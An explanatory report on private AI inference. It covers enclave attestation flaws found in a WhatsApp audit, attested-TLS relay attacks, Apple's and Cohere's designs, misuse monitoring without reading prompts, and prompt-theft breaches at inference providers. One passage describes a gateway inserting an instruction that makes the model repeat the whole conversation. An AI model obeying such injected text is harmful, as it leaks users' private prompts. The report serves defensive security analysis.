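WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises users' messages on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and Meta designed it so that its own staff could not read the messages. Hess and colleagues audited the service for Trail of Bits, a security company, in February 2025, before it launched. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit, with access to the source code and running machines, and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The full report appeared in August 2025. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, sets out the lessons for other developers.

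These were the eight high-severity issues:

| Missing check or safeguard | Consequence | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| No random number from the user's phone in the report | After breaking into one enclave once, an attacker could reuse its report and key indefinitely | Each report includes a random number from the phone's connection |
| No comparison of the patch level with AMD's certificate | Compromised old firmware could pass as up to date | The app checks the level in the certificate |
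| No restriction on which AMD chips could sign | A key extracted from any such chip, anywhere, could sign an acceptable report | Partial: Meta registers its machines and logs a hash of each chip's certificate |
| No measurement of certain startup settings | An insider could make the enclave load extra code without changing the measurement | The enclave accepts only a fixed set of settings, with restricted characters |
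| No measurement of the tables that describe the hardware | The hypervisor could add a fake device able to read and change enclave memory | New startup software compares the tables with a hash included in the measurement |
| No reproducible build | One engineer could add malicious code that reviewers were unlikely to find | Partial: automated builds from recorded sources, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the result |
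| No enforcement of categories in the transparency log | Researchers could not reliably list every version that handled user data | The app accepts entries only from trusted categories |
| No check of the GPU's report | The service had no proof that the GPU was genuine and in confidential mode | The enclave checks the GPUs and the switches between them before starting |

A correct measurement did not prevent the problems with startup settings and hardware tables. The hardware hashed the approved software accurately, but that software then read other data supplied by the host, which the measurement did not cover. Trail of Bits advises developers to either include all such data in the measurement or treat it as hostile.

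Keys extracted from some AMD processors are freely available online, and Hess and colleagues found that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. An attacker could therefore sign a false report with a leaked key and present a valid certificate with it, and a revocation check would not have caught this. The hospital can reduce the risk by accepting only chips that the cloud company has listed as its own, if it trusts the list.

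Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight unresolved, all rated low or informational, and gave reasons for each. The April summary says that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, because the full report lists two of the high-severity issues as only partly resolved. The auditors found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or kept it afterwards. They did not test physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

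Trail of Bits says that negative testing, in which developers deliberately supply bad inputs and confirm that the system rejects them, would have caught many of the issues. The hospital could test its own software this way by giving it an expired report, one with debug mode on, and one with a single changed byte, and checking that it ends the connection each time.

### A genuine report on the wrong connection

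Meta fixed its replay problem by putting a random number from the phone's connection into each report. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden have since shown that this is not enough to tie a report to a connection.

Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret and encryption keys, as NVIDIA's driver and GPU do. The server also presents a certificate containing a public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed putting the enclave's report inside the certificate, so developers would not have to modify their TLS software. Cocos AI and WhatsApp's service took this approach.

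The certificate's key signs the handshake but does not encrypt the notes. A report tied to that key links the key to an enclave, but does not prove that the same enclave is at the other end of the connection. Anyone who obtained the private key could use it with the genuine report to set up their own encrypted connection with the hospital. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) emphasizes this danger.

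Sardar's group studied two kinds of attack. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection meant for one server to a compromised machine whose report the client also accepts. In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine enclave's report on a connection the attacker controls. News coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) tended to conflate the two. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reported diversion attacks on Intel's version of the certificate method and on a draft internet standard. A second study assumed that developers had fixed diversion attacks and looked for remaining relay attacks.

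Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, modelled the TLS handshake mathematically and analysed it with ProVerif, a program that searches such models for attacks. The model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity, and it allows the attacker to learn the enclave's temporary private key. The paper defines three levels of protection. The weakest ties the report to the shared Diffie-Hellman secret, the next to the keys that encrypt the handshake, and the strongest to the keys that encrypt the user's data. A connection that meets a higher level also meets the lower ones.

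They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. An earlier version of the draft by Sardar and colleagues gives the result for each:

| Data tied to the report | Where it is used | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random number that the client sends in every TLS handshake | Meta's service, as first listed | None |
| Separate random number for attestation | No system listed | None |
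| "Early exporter", a value derived during the handshake | No system listed | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | No system listed | None |
| Attestation number and early exporter | No system listed | Shared secret |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification | None |
| Attestation number, early exporter and server's public key | A draft internet standard | Shared secret |

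None of the seven reached the level that protects the hospital's notes. The researchers' own proposal, which changes the server's signature on the handshake, reaches the middle level. They suspect that no method that works only within the handshake can reach the highest.

The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, as affected. Sardar and colleagues apply the same CVE number to the other systems. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives the vulnerability a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as complex and dependent on local access. The attacker must first extract the temporary private key, which NVD says might be possible through physical access or information leaking from the processor. There was no patch when NVD published the record in March 2026.

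How much this matters depends on how hard the key is to steal. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding, but say that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the enclave. An attacker who can take the key from the hospital's server might also be able to read the notes there. But if the hospital accepts any genuine AMD chip, an attacker could instead run the approved software on their own machine, extract a key there and divert the hospital's connection to that machine. Sardar and colleagues add that faulty random numbers could make a key predictable, and cite a 2025 flaw in some AMD processors as evidence that such faults occur. They do not claim that this flaw exposed any of the systems they studied.

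Other developers have acted on the research. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code in July 2026, and the draft standard was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published a high-severity warning that month and a critical one in August. Cocos AI, which had announced the problem in February, added two critical warnings in August. Privasys, another affected developer, abandoned the method in September. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable that month, and their timeline of vendors' responses includes none from Meta. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, agrees in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research is sound but argues that the fault lies in a particular protocol design, not in the hardware or in attestation itself. That distinction is fair, and it means better software can fix the problem.

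The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard way to combine attestation with TLS. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. Its members have not settled on a design. Sardar and colleagues want the two computers to finish the handshake first and then exchange a report tied to the completed connection, which they believe can reach the highest level. The hospital's software would hold back the notes until that report had passed. Trail of Bits also recommends a scheme of this kind, although its auditors had not found the relay weakness in Meta's service. Other drafts before the group still place the report inside the handshake.

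*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another method, outside the seven. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the server picks a secret number *y* and sends the public value *Y* = *g*^*y*. The proposed system, TLSLatch, puts a hash of *Y* into the report:

*b* = *H*(server role, group, *Y*)

Here "group" identifies the mathematical setting the two computers agreed to use. The client computes *b* from the *Y* it received. An attacker who substitutes a different *Y* gets the wrong hash, and one who copies the enclave's *Y* cannot derive the encryption keys without *y*. The design works only if the software requesting the report knows that *Y* came from a connection that ends inside the enclave. Sardar and colleagues argue that a report must include a shared secret to stop relay attacks. *Y* is public, so the two research teams disagree about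 what is sufficient.

Another, simpler remedy for diversion is to verify whose machine is answering. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation owns the server, so an attacker's own machine would fail the check even if it had a genuine chip and ran the approved software. This would also close the gap WhatsApp's auditors found, which was that any AMD chip could sign a report.

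### The hospital's checklist

Suppose the cloud company offers the hospital a server with an AMD processor and one NVIDIA B200. The hospital's software requests the reports and fills in this checklist:

| Check | What the hospital finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | Both reports match the number just sent | Pass |
| Signatures and revocation | The chains lead to AMD and NVIDIA, with no revoked certificates | Pass |
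| Patch level | AMD's certificate shows the latest required version | Pass |
| Owner of the machine | The processor is on the cloud company's signed list | Pass |
| GPU | Confidential mode is on and the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values | Pass |
| Debug mode and other settings | Debug is off and the remaining settings match the hospital's policy | Pass |
| Operating system and startup software | The measurement matches the one the specialist computed from source | Pass |
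| Program that handles the notes | The machine downloads and builds it after startup, so the measurement does not cover it | Fail |
| Link to the connection | The report is tied to the keys of the completed connection | Pass |

The failing entry resembles a fault Bednar found at Venice in August 2026. The gateway there built its code at startup instead of running a fixed, measured program. On the hospital's server, the program could change between restarts and start copying the notes while every other entry stayed the same.

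The hospital's software closes the connection without sending any notes. The hospital asks the model owner to put the finished program into the measured image, publish its source with a reproducible build, and enter the new measurement in a transparency log. Until then, hospital staff can test the service with notes about invented patients. When the new image is ready, the software runs the whole checklist again with a new random number.

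## Running a service whose operator cannot read the prompts

When every entry on the checklist passes, the hospital can send its notes to one approved machine. But a commercial service may run hundreds of machines, with engineers who repair them and software that changes every few weeks. The additional machines, the repairs and the software updates can each give the operator access to the prompts again, so the company has to design the whole service to prevent its own staff from reading them.

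In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service of this kind that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, restates five requirements for the service. The servers must keep nothing from a request after answering it ("stateless computation"), and technology must enforce the service's promises. Nobody may have special access to a running machine. An attacker must not be able to single out one user ("non-targetability"), and outsiders must be able to check the software.

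### Where the prompt becomes readable

The user's software encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), a gateway usually then forwards the encrypted prompt to the protected machine, where a program called a proxy decrypts it and passes it to the program that runs the model. The gateway may belong to a company that resells the service. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also decrypts prompts only inside the protected processor and GPU in its Model Vault service, according to its director of serving inference in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

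A gateway can still read and alter anything sent unencrypted. This created a flaw at Venice, the reseller that Bednar audited. The user's software supplied a key for encrypting the answer, but that key travelled in plain text beside the encrypted prompt, and Venice's server rewrote the unencrypted part of every request. In November 2026 a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider could substitute another key and read the answers, even if the enclave worked as designed. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem. Sending the key inside the encrypted message would prevent the substitution.

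### Taking away the administrator's login

When an ordinary server misbehaves, an engineer logs in through a remote shell, a program that accepts typed commands over the network. On the hospital's server, that engineer could read patient notes. Apple allows no such access to its *Private Cloud Compute* servers, even during an outage, and no way to add it later by loading more software. Apple, quoted in Gruber (2024), says the servers have no remote shell, cannot enter developer mode and lack debugging tools.

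If a company keeps the shell and only tells its staff not to use it, they can still use it to get in, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025) points out. Attestation can't show whether administrators obeyed a rule, but a specialist with the source code can confirm that the measured software contains no shell. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, recommends also removing package managers and other components that could change the machine after startup.

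Engineers then have to diagnose faults from whatever the machine sends out, which can leak prompts. A program that fails on an unusual patient note might copy the note into its error message. Apple requires metrics and error logs to reach its engineers in ways that preserve privacy. One way is to send only counts, timings and numbered error codes, but this makes faults harder to trace. A shortcut left for developers can also undo the protection. According to Miller, this happened with a server that attackers breached at the inference company Phala.

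### Routing requests without naming the user

An attacker who has compromised one of the service's servers, perhaps by tampering with its hardware, could send all of the hospital's notes to that server if they can also influence the routing. Non-targetability means that a limited break-in must not let anyone steer a particular user's requests this way. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the idea new to machine learning and noted that it also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data.

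The usual approach is to prevent the service from identifying which requests come from the hospital. A relay run by a separate company can forward each request so that the service sees the relay's network address instead of the sender's. The relay can identify the sender but cannot decrypt the prompt. To confirm that the sender is a paying customer, the service can accept a signed token that carries no name. Gloria Z warns that the timing and volume of traffic may still reveal who a user is.

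If an attacker controls *k* of *N* servers and requests go to servers at random, the chance that at least one of *r* requests reaches a compromised server is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*r*

If a hospital sends 500 notes a day to a service that routes requests at random among 1,000 servers, one of them compromised, there is a 39% chance each day that at least one note reaches the compromised server. On average, the attacker would get one of the hospital's notes every two days, mixed with a random sample of other customers' prompts. An attacker who could steer the hospital's requests to that server would get all 500 notes every day.

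Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated deployment, so random routing cannot hide which requests come from the hospital. Anyone who knows which servers are assigned to the hospital knows that the notes processed there are the hospital's. However, the hospital does not share a model server with other customers.

### Working data and saved conversations

As a model reads a prompt, it builds up working data so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every word it writes. In Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes each:

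80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

A 6,000-token patient file therefore produces about 2 GB of working data. If a doctor asks a follow-up question, the service can answer faster by reusing this data. But the data is derived from the file and needs the same protection, and a service that keeps it between questions is no longer stateless. To stay stateless, the service has to delete the data after each answer and process the file again for the next question.

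Services also save working data so they can reuse it when many prompts begin with the same text. If customers share this store, one might learn from an unusually quick response that another has already sent a particular document. Keeping a separate store for each customer avoids this but uses more memory.

The conversation can stay on the user's device, which sends the earlier messages again with each new question. This suits a stateless service, although long conversations take more computation. Alternatively, the service can store the conversation encrypted under a key the customer controls. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says it is developing this kind of storage. The enclave needs the key whenever it continues a saved conversation, so the customer's software should check the machine each time before releasing the key.

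### Publishing updates

A careless or malicious update could start copying prompts. Apple guards against this with its public log of production builds, which users' devices check before connecting. The programmer Willison (2024) considered these technical guarantees the most impressive part of the design because they address the privacy risk from later code changes.

An urgent security fix is harder to handle. If the company publishes the fix before installing it everywhere, attackers can study it to find the hole it closes. If the company installs it first, users' devices will reject the updated servers or have to trust software that nobody outside the company has seen. The company must also withdraw approval from the old version, or the operator could go back to it and exploit the known hole. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure,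 lists software updates and incidents among the challenges of such designs.

### What outsiders can check in four services

| Service | Status | What outsiders can check | What still rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use; extension to Google Cloud announced in June 2026 | Images of every production build, and proof that a server runs one of them | That the Google Cloud version matches Apple's description, until researchers get the promised access |
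| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | In use | A public log of measurements, and a detailed outside audit | That the logged programs match the source code the auditors read |
| Cohere's Model Vault, encrypted tier | Available since 16 September 2026 | That the hardware and software match values registered with Intel | That the software does not log or export prompts |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Small pilot since 25 November 2026 | OpenAI says customers can verify the machines independently | Most of the design |

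Apple ran the first version of its service on computers it built itself. The version on Google Cloud uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says its five requirements have not changed. It has promised to publish the software and give researchers access to working machines in a special research mode. Apfelpatient, a German site that covers Apple, cautions that the June announcement described the system Apple was aiming for. An updated security guide and details of the research programme were due later in 2026.

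Meta's service has had the closest public inspection, but outsiders still cannot reproduce its builds.

Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks reports for customers. Its director told Kerner that every inference returns a report on the hardware, software and security policies. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect the prompt, so the hospital would need to check one before sending notes. Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere verifies the machine only at startup or for each request. Cohere plans to publish the full source code that serves the model so auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data.

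OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes confidential hardware that keeps prompts and answers from OpenAI's engineers while the model runs. In late November, OpenAI still labelled the product "Alpha" and had given no date for general release. The company was adding confidential computing capacity, which suggests that hardware supply is one limit on the rollout.

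Outside researchers have shown that such a service can be built without secret technology. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that runs on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, attests both the processor and the GPU, and keeps software logs that outsiders can verify. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the prototype's own additions took less than 10% of the time the GPU needed to run the model. The confidential hardware added further overhead.

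### Customers who hold the storage and the keys

Some AI companies let customers control the records of their prompts but do not hide the prompts while the model runs. Anthropic's scheme grew out of a dispute over data retention. In 2026 the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Kerner, citing press reports, says Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change.

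Anthropic announced a replacement in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep activity data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Customers choose which of these controls to turn on. Anthropic aimed to make the system broadly available in the autumn, and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready.

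Anthropic would then no longer hold a 30-day archive of the hospital's notes. A thief who broke into Anthropic's storage would not find them, and the hospital's own audit log would record who had opened the files. But the announcement describes no protection for a prompt while the model is processing it, so the hospital would still be relying on Anthropic and its cloud partner not to look at the notes then. The hospital must also let the monitoring software use the keys, because that software has to read the stored data.

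The two approaches can work together. An enclave could hide the notes during processing, and the hospital could then store the conversation encrypted with its own key. OpenAI's business privacy programme combines them in roughly this way, pairing Private Inference with a system for detecting misuse.

### Detecting misuse without reading the prompts

If an AI company cannot read prompts, its staff cannot look for customers who are planning a cyberattack or trying to develop a biological weapon. Automated filters can check each prompt and then discard it, but they miss plans spread over many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic gives the same reason for storing data, and adds that thieves sometimes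 use a business customer's stolen login. Their requests may each look normal until somebody compares them with the customer's usual requests.

Some part of the system therefore has to store information about earlier requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, is quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) as saying that nothing can detect behaviour over time without keeping some representation of it. The dispute is over who holds this information and who may look at it.

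OpenAI's Private Safety Processing leaves a customer's content on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. Automated software compares related interactions. When it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer can choose to share the relevant content to appeal or explain what happened.

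OpenAI did not mention enclaves when it announced this system in August. It promised that staff would have no access to the content, but did not explain how a customer could check what the software did with it. OpenAI has since published a white paper on the system.

In an essay, Gloria Z argues that enclaves can supply this kind of check and that society can prevent misuse without giving up private AI. The software can apply rules to every prompt, and the hardware can prove that this software is running. The essay came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, and does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

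In such a service, the enclave would decrypt a prompt and run it through a safety filter before the model processed it. If the filter flagged the prompt, the enclave would pass it to a second private system, which would handle it under its own rules. The software could also require proof of a user's age without collecting their name, and add a summary of its workload to a log that nobody could secretly change. An auditor would read the source code and compare its measurement with the signed report, without seeing any conversations. The same method could let outsiders check that a government was not using an AI service to spy on people.

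Private-inference companies already need most of these parts to win customers, so Gloria Z expects commercial demand to pay for much of the work. The essay acknowledges that a report covers only one enclave, so the operator could start another on the same machine with no filter. Users of the filtered enclave would still have their privacy, but the auditor would not know whether anybody was using the model without restrictions.

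### Objections to private monitoring

A filter inside an enclave can read everything, and its alerts can carry information out of it. An alert that contains only one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels carries six bits, far too few to hold a patient's notes. But an operator who could secretly change the filter could make one category mean "mentions HIV" and learn which customers were discussing it. The hospital therefore has to trust the filter as much as the rest of the software.

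Publishing the filter would let the hospital's specialist inspect it, but attackers could also test prompts against a copy until they found wording that got through. The company could instead publish the code that limits what an alert can contain, keep the filter's weights secret and include their hash in the measurement. The hospital would know when the filter changed and how much an alert could reveal, but would need an auditor to say what triggered the filter. Gloria Z leaves open whether companies can keep such parts secret without making the software too hard to audit. Filters also need frequent updates as attackers adapt, and each update would need a new review.

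False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day and ten of them are part of dangerous plans. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,010 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. Staff who could read the prompts could quickly dismiss many of these, but staff who see only a category and a severity might cut off a hospital for discussing infectious diseases, or ignore an alert that mattered.

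The customer has to do the investigating instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that companies using Anthropic's scheme must supply staff to handle the alerts. Anthropic also has not said how long its monitoring window is, so customers cannot judge whether an attacker could escape notice by spreading requests over several weeks. Gogia says OpenAI's system was never meant to be a forensic record and that zero data retention only moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer. Police and courts may lose evidence as well. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts it as a benefit that nobody can get users' prompts by subpoena from a company that has no access to them.

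This division of work suits a bank whose employee's password was stolen, because the bank wants to find the thief. It works badly when the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic's announcement describes sending alerts to the customer but does not explain what happens if the customer ignores them. OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity and could close the account, but it would have to do so without seeing the evidence, since a guilty customer has no reason to share it.

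OpenAI makes one exception to its promise. Even for customers with zero data retention, it keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because American law requires AI companies to report apparent cases. An enclave that never released any content would prevent this review. OpenAI would have to write the exception into the measured software, where customers could see exactly what it allowed, or find another way to comply.

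## Finding leaks in the software inside the enclave

When every entry on the checklist passes, the hospital knows which software the machine loaded, but not whether that software keeps a copy of the notes or has a bug that could let an intruder in. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* ("ZDR" is zero data retention), Kang (2026) points out that an approved program could return correct answers while logging every prompt to the host. The measurement would still match the reference value, because the approved version already contained the logging.

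A contract cannot rule this out either. Kang cites a disclosure by the software company Notion that Fireworks AI, an inference provider, had retained data despite agreeing by contract not to.

### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested what happens to prompts by planting bait, known as canary tokens, in about two million of them. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. The tokens were unique web links and fake keys to Amazon cloud accounts. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

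The bait exposed breaches at three inference providers. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The researchers had sent the provider with the largest breach a couple of hundred keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The thief got all of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief copied real customers' prompts too.

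A thief in that position would have got only encrypted data if customers had encrypted their prompts for an enclave. Other leaks involved no break-in:

| What happened to the prompts | How the researchers found out | Could a checked enclave have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers on an inference marketplace switched on logging and collected the requests they received | Somebody on home broadband in France tried passwords from two prompts | Yes, if the measured software kept no logs |
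| A routing service forwarded some requests to that marketplace without telling customers | A key that somebody later tried had passed through the router | Yes, because the router would have carried only encrypted prompts |
| A Chinese AI lab opened links it found in prompts | The lab fetched links from over half the seeded prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked against data collection or retention | Only if the measured software could not pass prompts on |

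Moore did not name the lab. According to Kang, the Chinese company MiniMax has admitted that its security system kept web addresses from prompts and later visited them, even when OpenRouter had marked the requests for zero retention.

Twenty-four days after the researchers sent another link in a prompt, somebody posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it was working from a stored copy.

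OpenRouter, the routing company that withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 model services, also removed three providers altogether. It had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), but Miller says they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to test providers continuously and is checking network paths for hidden forwarding.

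Canary tokens reveal a leak only if someone uses them, for example by opening a planted link or trying a planted key. A company that stored every prompt but never did either would look the same as one that deleted everything. The hospital could plant tokens in its notes about invented patients. An alarm would prove that notes had leaked, but months without an alarm would be very weak evidence that none had.

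### Phala's server in developer mode

The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, although Phala sells only enclave-based inference and its customers might have expected the hardware to stop this kind of theft. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave didn't protect. According to Kang, who cites Phala's incident report, the attacker could then read inference requests even though the hardware worked as designed. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

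Outsiders had some warning, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems. In those cases, Phala's production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. A customer's software can reject such a server automatically, but only if the measurement covers the setting that turns on bypass mode. A customer who buys through a reseller may also have to rely on the reseller to make that check.

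Phala handled between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day for OpenRouter in the month before 11 November, and none afterwards. The higher figure was only 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic. Miller notes that enclave providers are overrepresented among the three providers OpenRouter removed, but one company is too small a sample to show whether enclave providers suffer more breaches than ordinary ones.

Phala had dealt with a different attack five months earlier, described in its *Security incident notice* (2026). The attacker exploited a flaw in the interface customers use to manage their confidential virtual machines, adding a script that ran before the customer's own program and may have read secrets that the machine decrypts at startup. According to Phala's timeline, the attacker made the first change at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, before Phala's own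 monitoring had detected anything, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour later.

If the measurement covers startup scripts, an added script should change it. A customer who checked the machine again before each session could then catch the change, but one who checked only on the day of installation would miss it.

### NEAR AI's missing password

An attacker got inside the enclave at NEAR AI, another company that sells private inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The flaw let the attacker run code on one inference server and move from there into other parts of the company's infrastructure.

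Miller explains the cause in more detail. SGLang has a route (an address that accepts one kind of request) for loading new weights into a running model. The route runs some of the data it receives as code, so administrators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI's published configuration files never set one. The company's own proxy should have blocked outside requests to the route, but a second bug let one through.

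NEAR AI's report mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy bug. Miller's explanation is more convincing because it points to NEAR AI's public configuration and code changes. It means fixing SGLang alone would leave some of the company's own mistakes unfixed.

On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the enclave. Two customers' access keys were visible in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations or uploaded files in the chat product.

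The attacker's code was running inside the enclave, where prompts are readable, so there was no hardware fault to report. NEAR AI makes the same point in its report.

NEAR AI revoked the exposed keys, replaced its credentials and updated all its inference servers. It contacted users whose accounts or agents the intruder had accessed, but has not said whether it told the people whose requests passed through the server that day, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026). Brave, the browser maker, runs some of its assistant's chats in a NEAR AI enclave. NEAR AI has not said whether the breached server handled any of them.

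### What volunteer auditors saw and missed

NEAR AI's code and settings were public, and Teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had published reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September they noted that only the proxy blocked outside requests to those routes. They did not discover that one route could run code or that the proxy had a hole in it, as Teemoon acknowledges in its account of the incident.

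According to Miller, such reviewers usually collect the attestation evidence and look for gaps, places where the host could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without the report showing it. The unmeasured startup settings that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's service were such a gap. Public logs of reports and code changes also let reviewers work out later what was running on a given day.

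This method is less suited to finding the flaw in Venice's encryption, which would let an insider swap a key and read the answers without tampering with the enclave. The four volunteer reviews that missed it, two of them by Bednar, all covered the relevant code. KTibow, who found it, had been investigating which companies run the models that other services resell. That may have drawn attention to what the servers in between could do with a message.

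KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation. Its answer would then include the earlier prompts, so the flaw put prompts at risk as well as answers. NEAR AI designed the message format, and Phala kept it as an older option.

Few people are paid to look for such problems. Miller knows of no private-inference provider that offers a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, for this software. The only professional audit Miller found was zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025). Dstack is open-source software for running programs in confidential virtual machines, and Phala, NEAR AI and Venice's encrypted service all depend on it. Two consultants examined parts of the code between 26 May and 13 June 2025, more than a year before the November attacks. They did not review SGLang or NEAR AI's proxy.

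Published source code is therefore only a start for the hospital. It should ask who has read the current version, whether they examined the proxy and the model server as well as the attestation code, and whether the company fixed what they reported. Teemoon's warning about the missing password was public for more than two months before someone broke in.

### Checking a program while it runs

NEAR AI's server could have passed an attestation check during the attack, because the hardware measures software as it loads and the intruder's code arrived later. Run-time attestation is meant to close this gap by reporting what a program does after it starts.

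*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that an attacker has taken over a program that uses both a CPU and a GPU. Such an attacker usually makes the program jump somewhere its developers never intended. Before the program runs, the verifier maps every permitted jump from one block of instructions to another. A trusted monitor then records the jumps the program makes, and the verifier looks for any that are not on the map.

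A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one would produce too much data. The threads run in groups of 32, called warps. Threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard records one entry per warp. It also records which GPU program the processor launches at each point. Otherwise an attacker could swap one approved program for another without either program making a forbidden jump, for example to give a robot a model that rarely reports obstacles.

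The researchers reproduced a known attack in which oversized input makes a GPU program jump to an address the attacker chooses, and WarpGuard detected it. They tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, and have not yet shown that it can keep up with a data-centre server. WarpGuard assumes that the operating system and the GPU driver have not been compromised. It is not designed to detect newly injected code, so it would probably have missed the NEAR AI intruder, who used a normal SGLang feature to turn incoming data into code.

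### Proving that a program keeps no copy

An auditor can overlook a bug, and a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule in every run the proof's model describes. Kang's project, Confine, applies it to zero data retention in two separate designs, Verity and Bastion.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An inference service designed for verification | The executable compiled from llama2.c, an existing program, without changes |
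| Model | Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout, with about 7 billion parameters |
| Proved about data | A successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the encrypted channel of the client that asked | The program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |
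| Proved about the computation | The service runs the model correctly | Nothing about whether the answer is correct |

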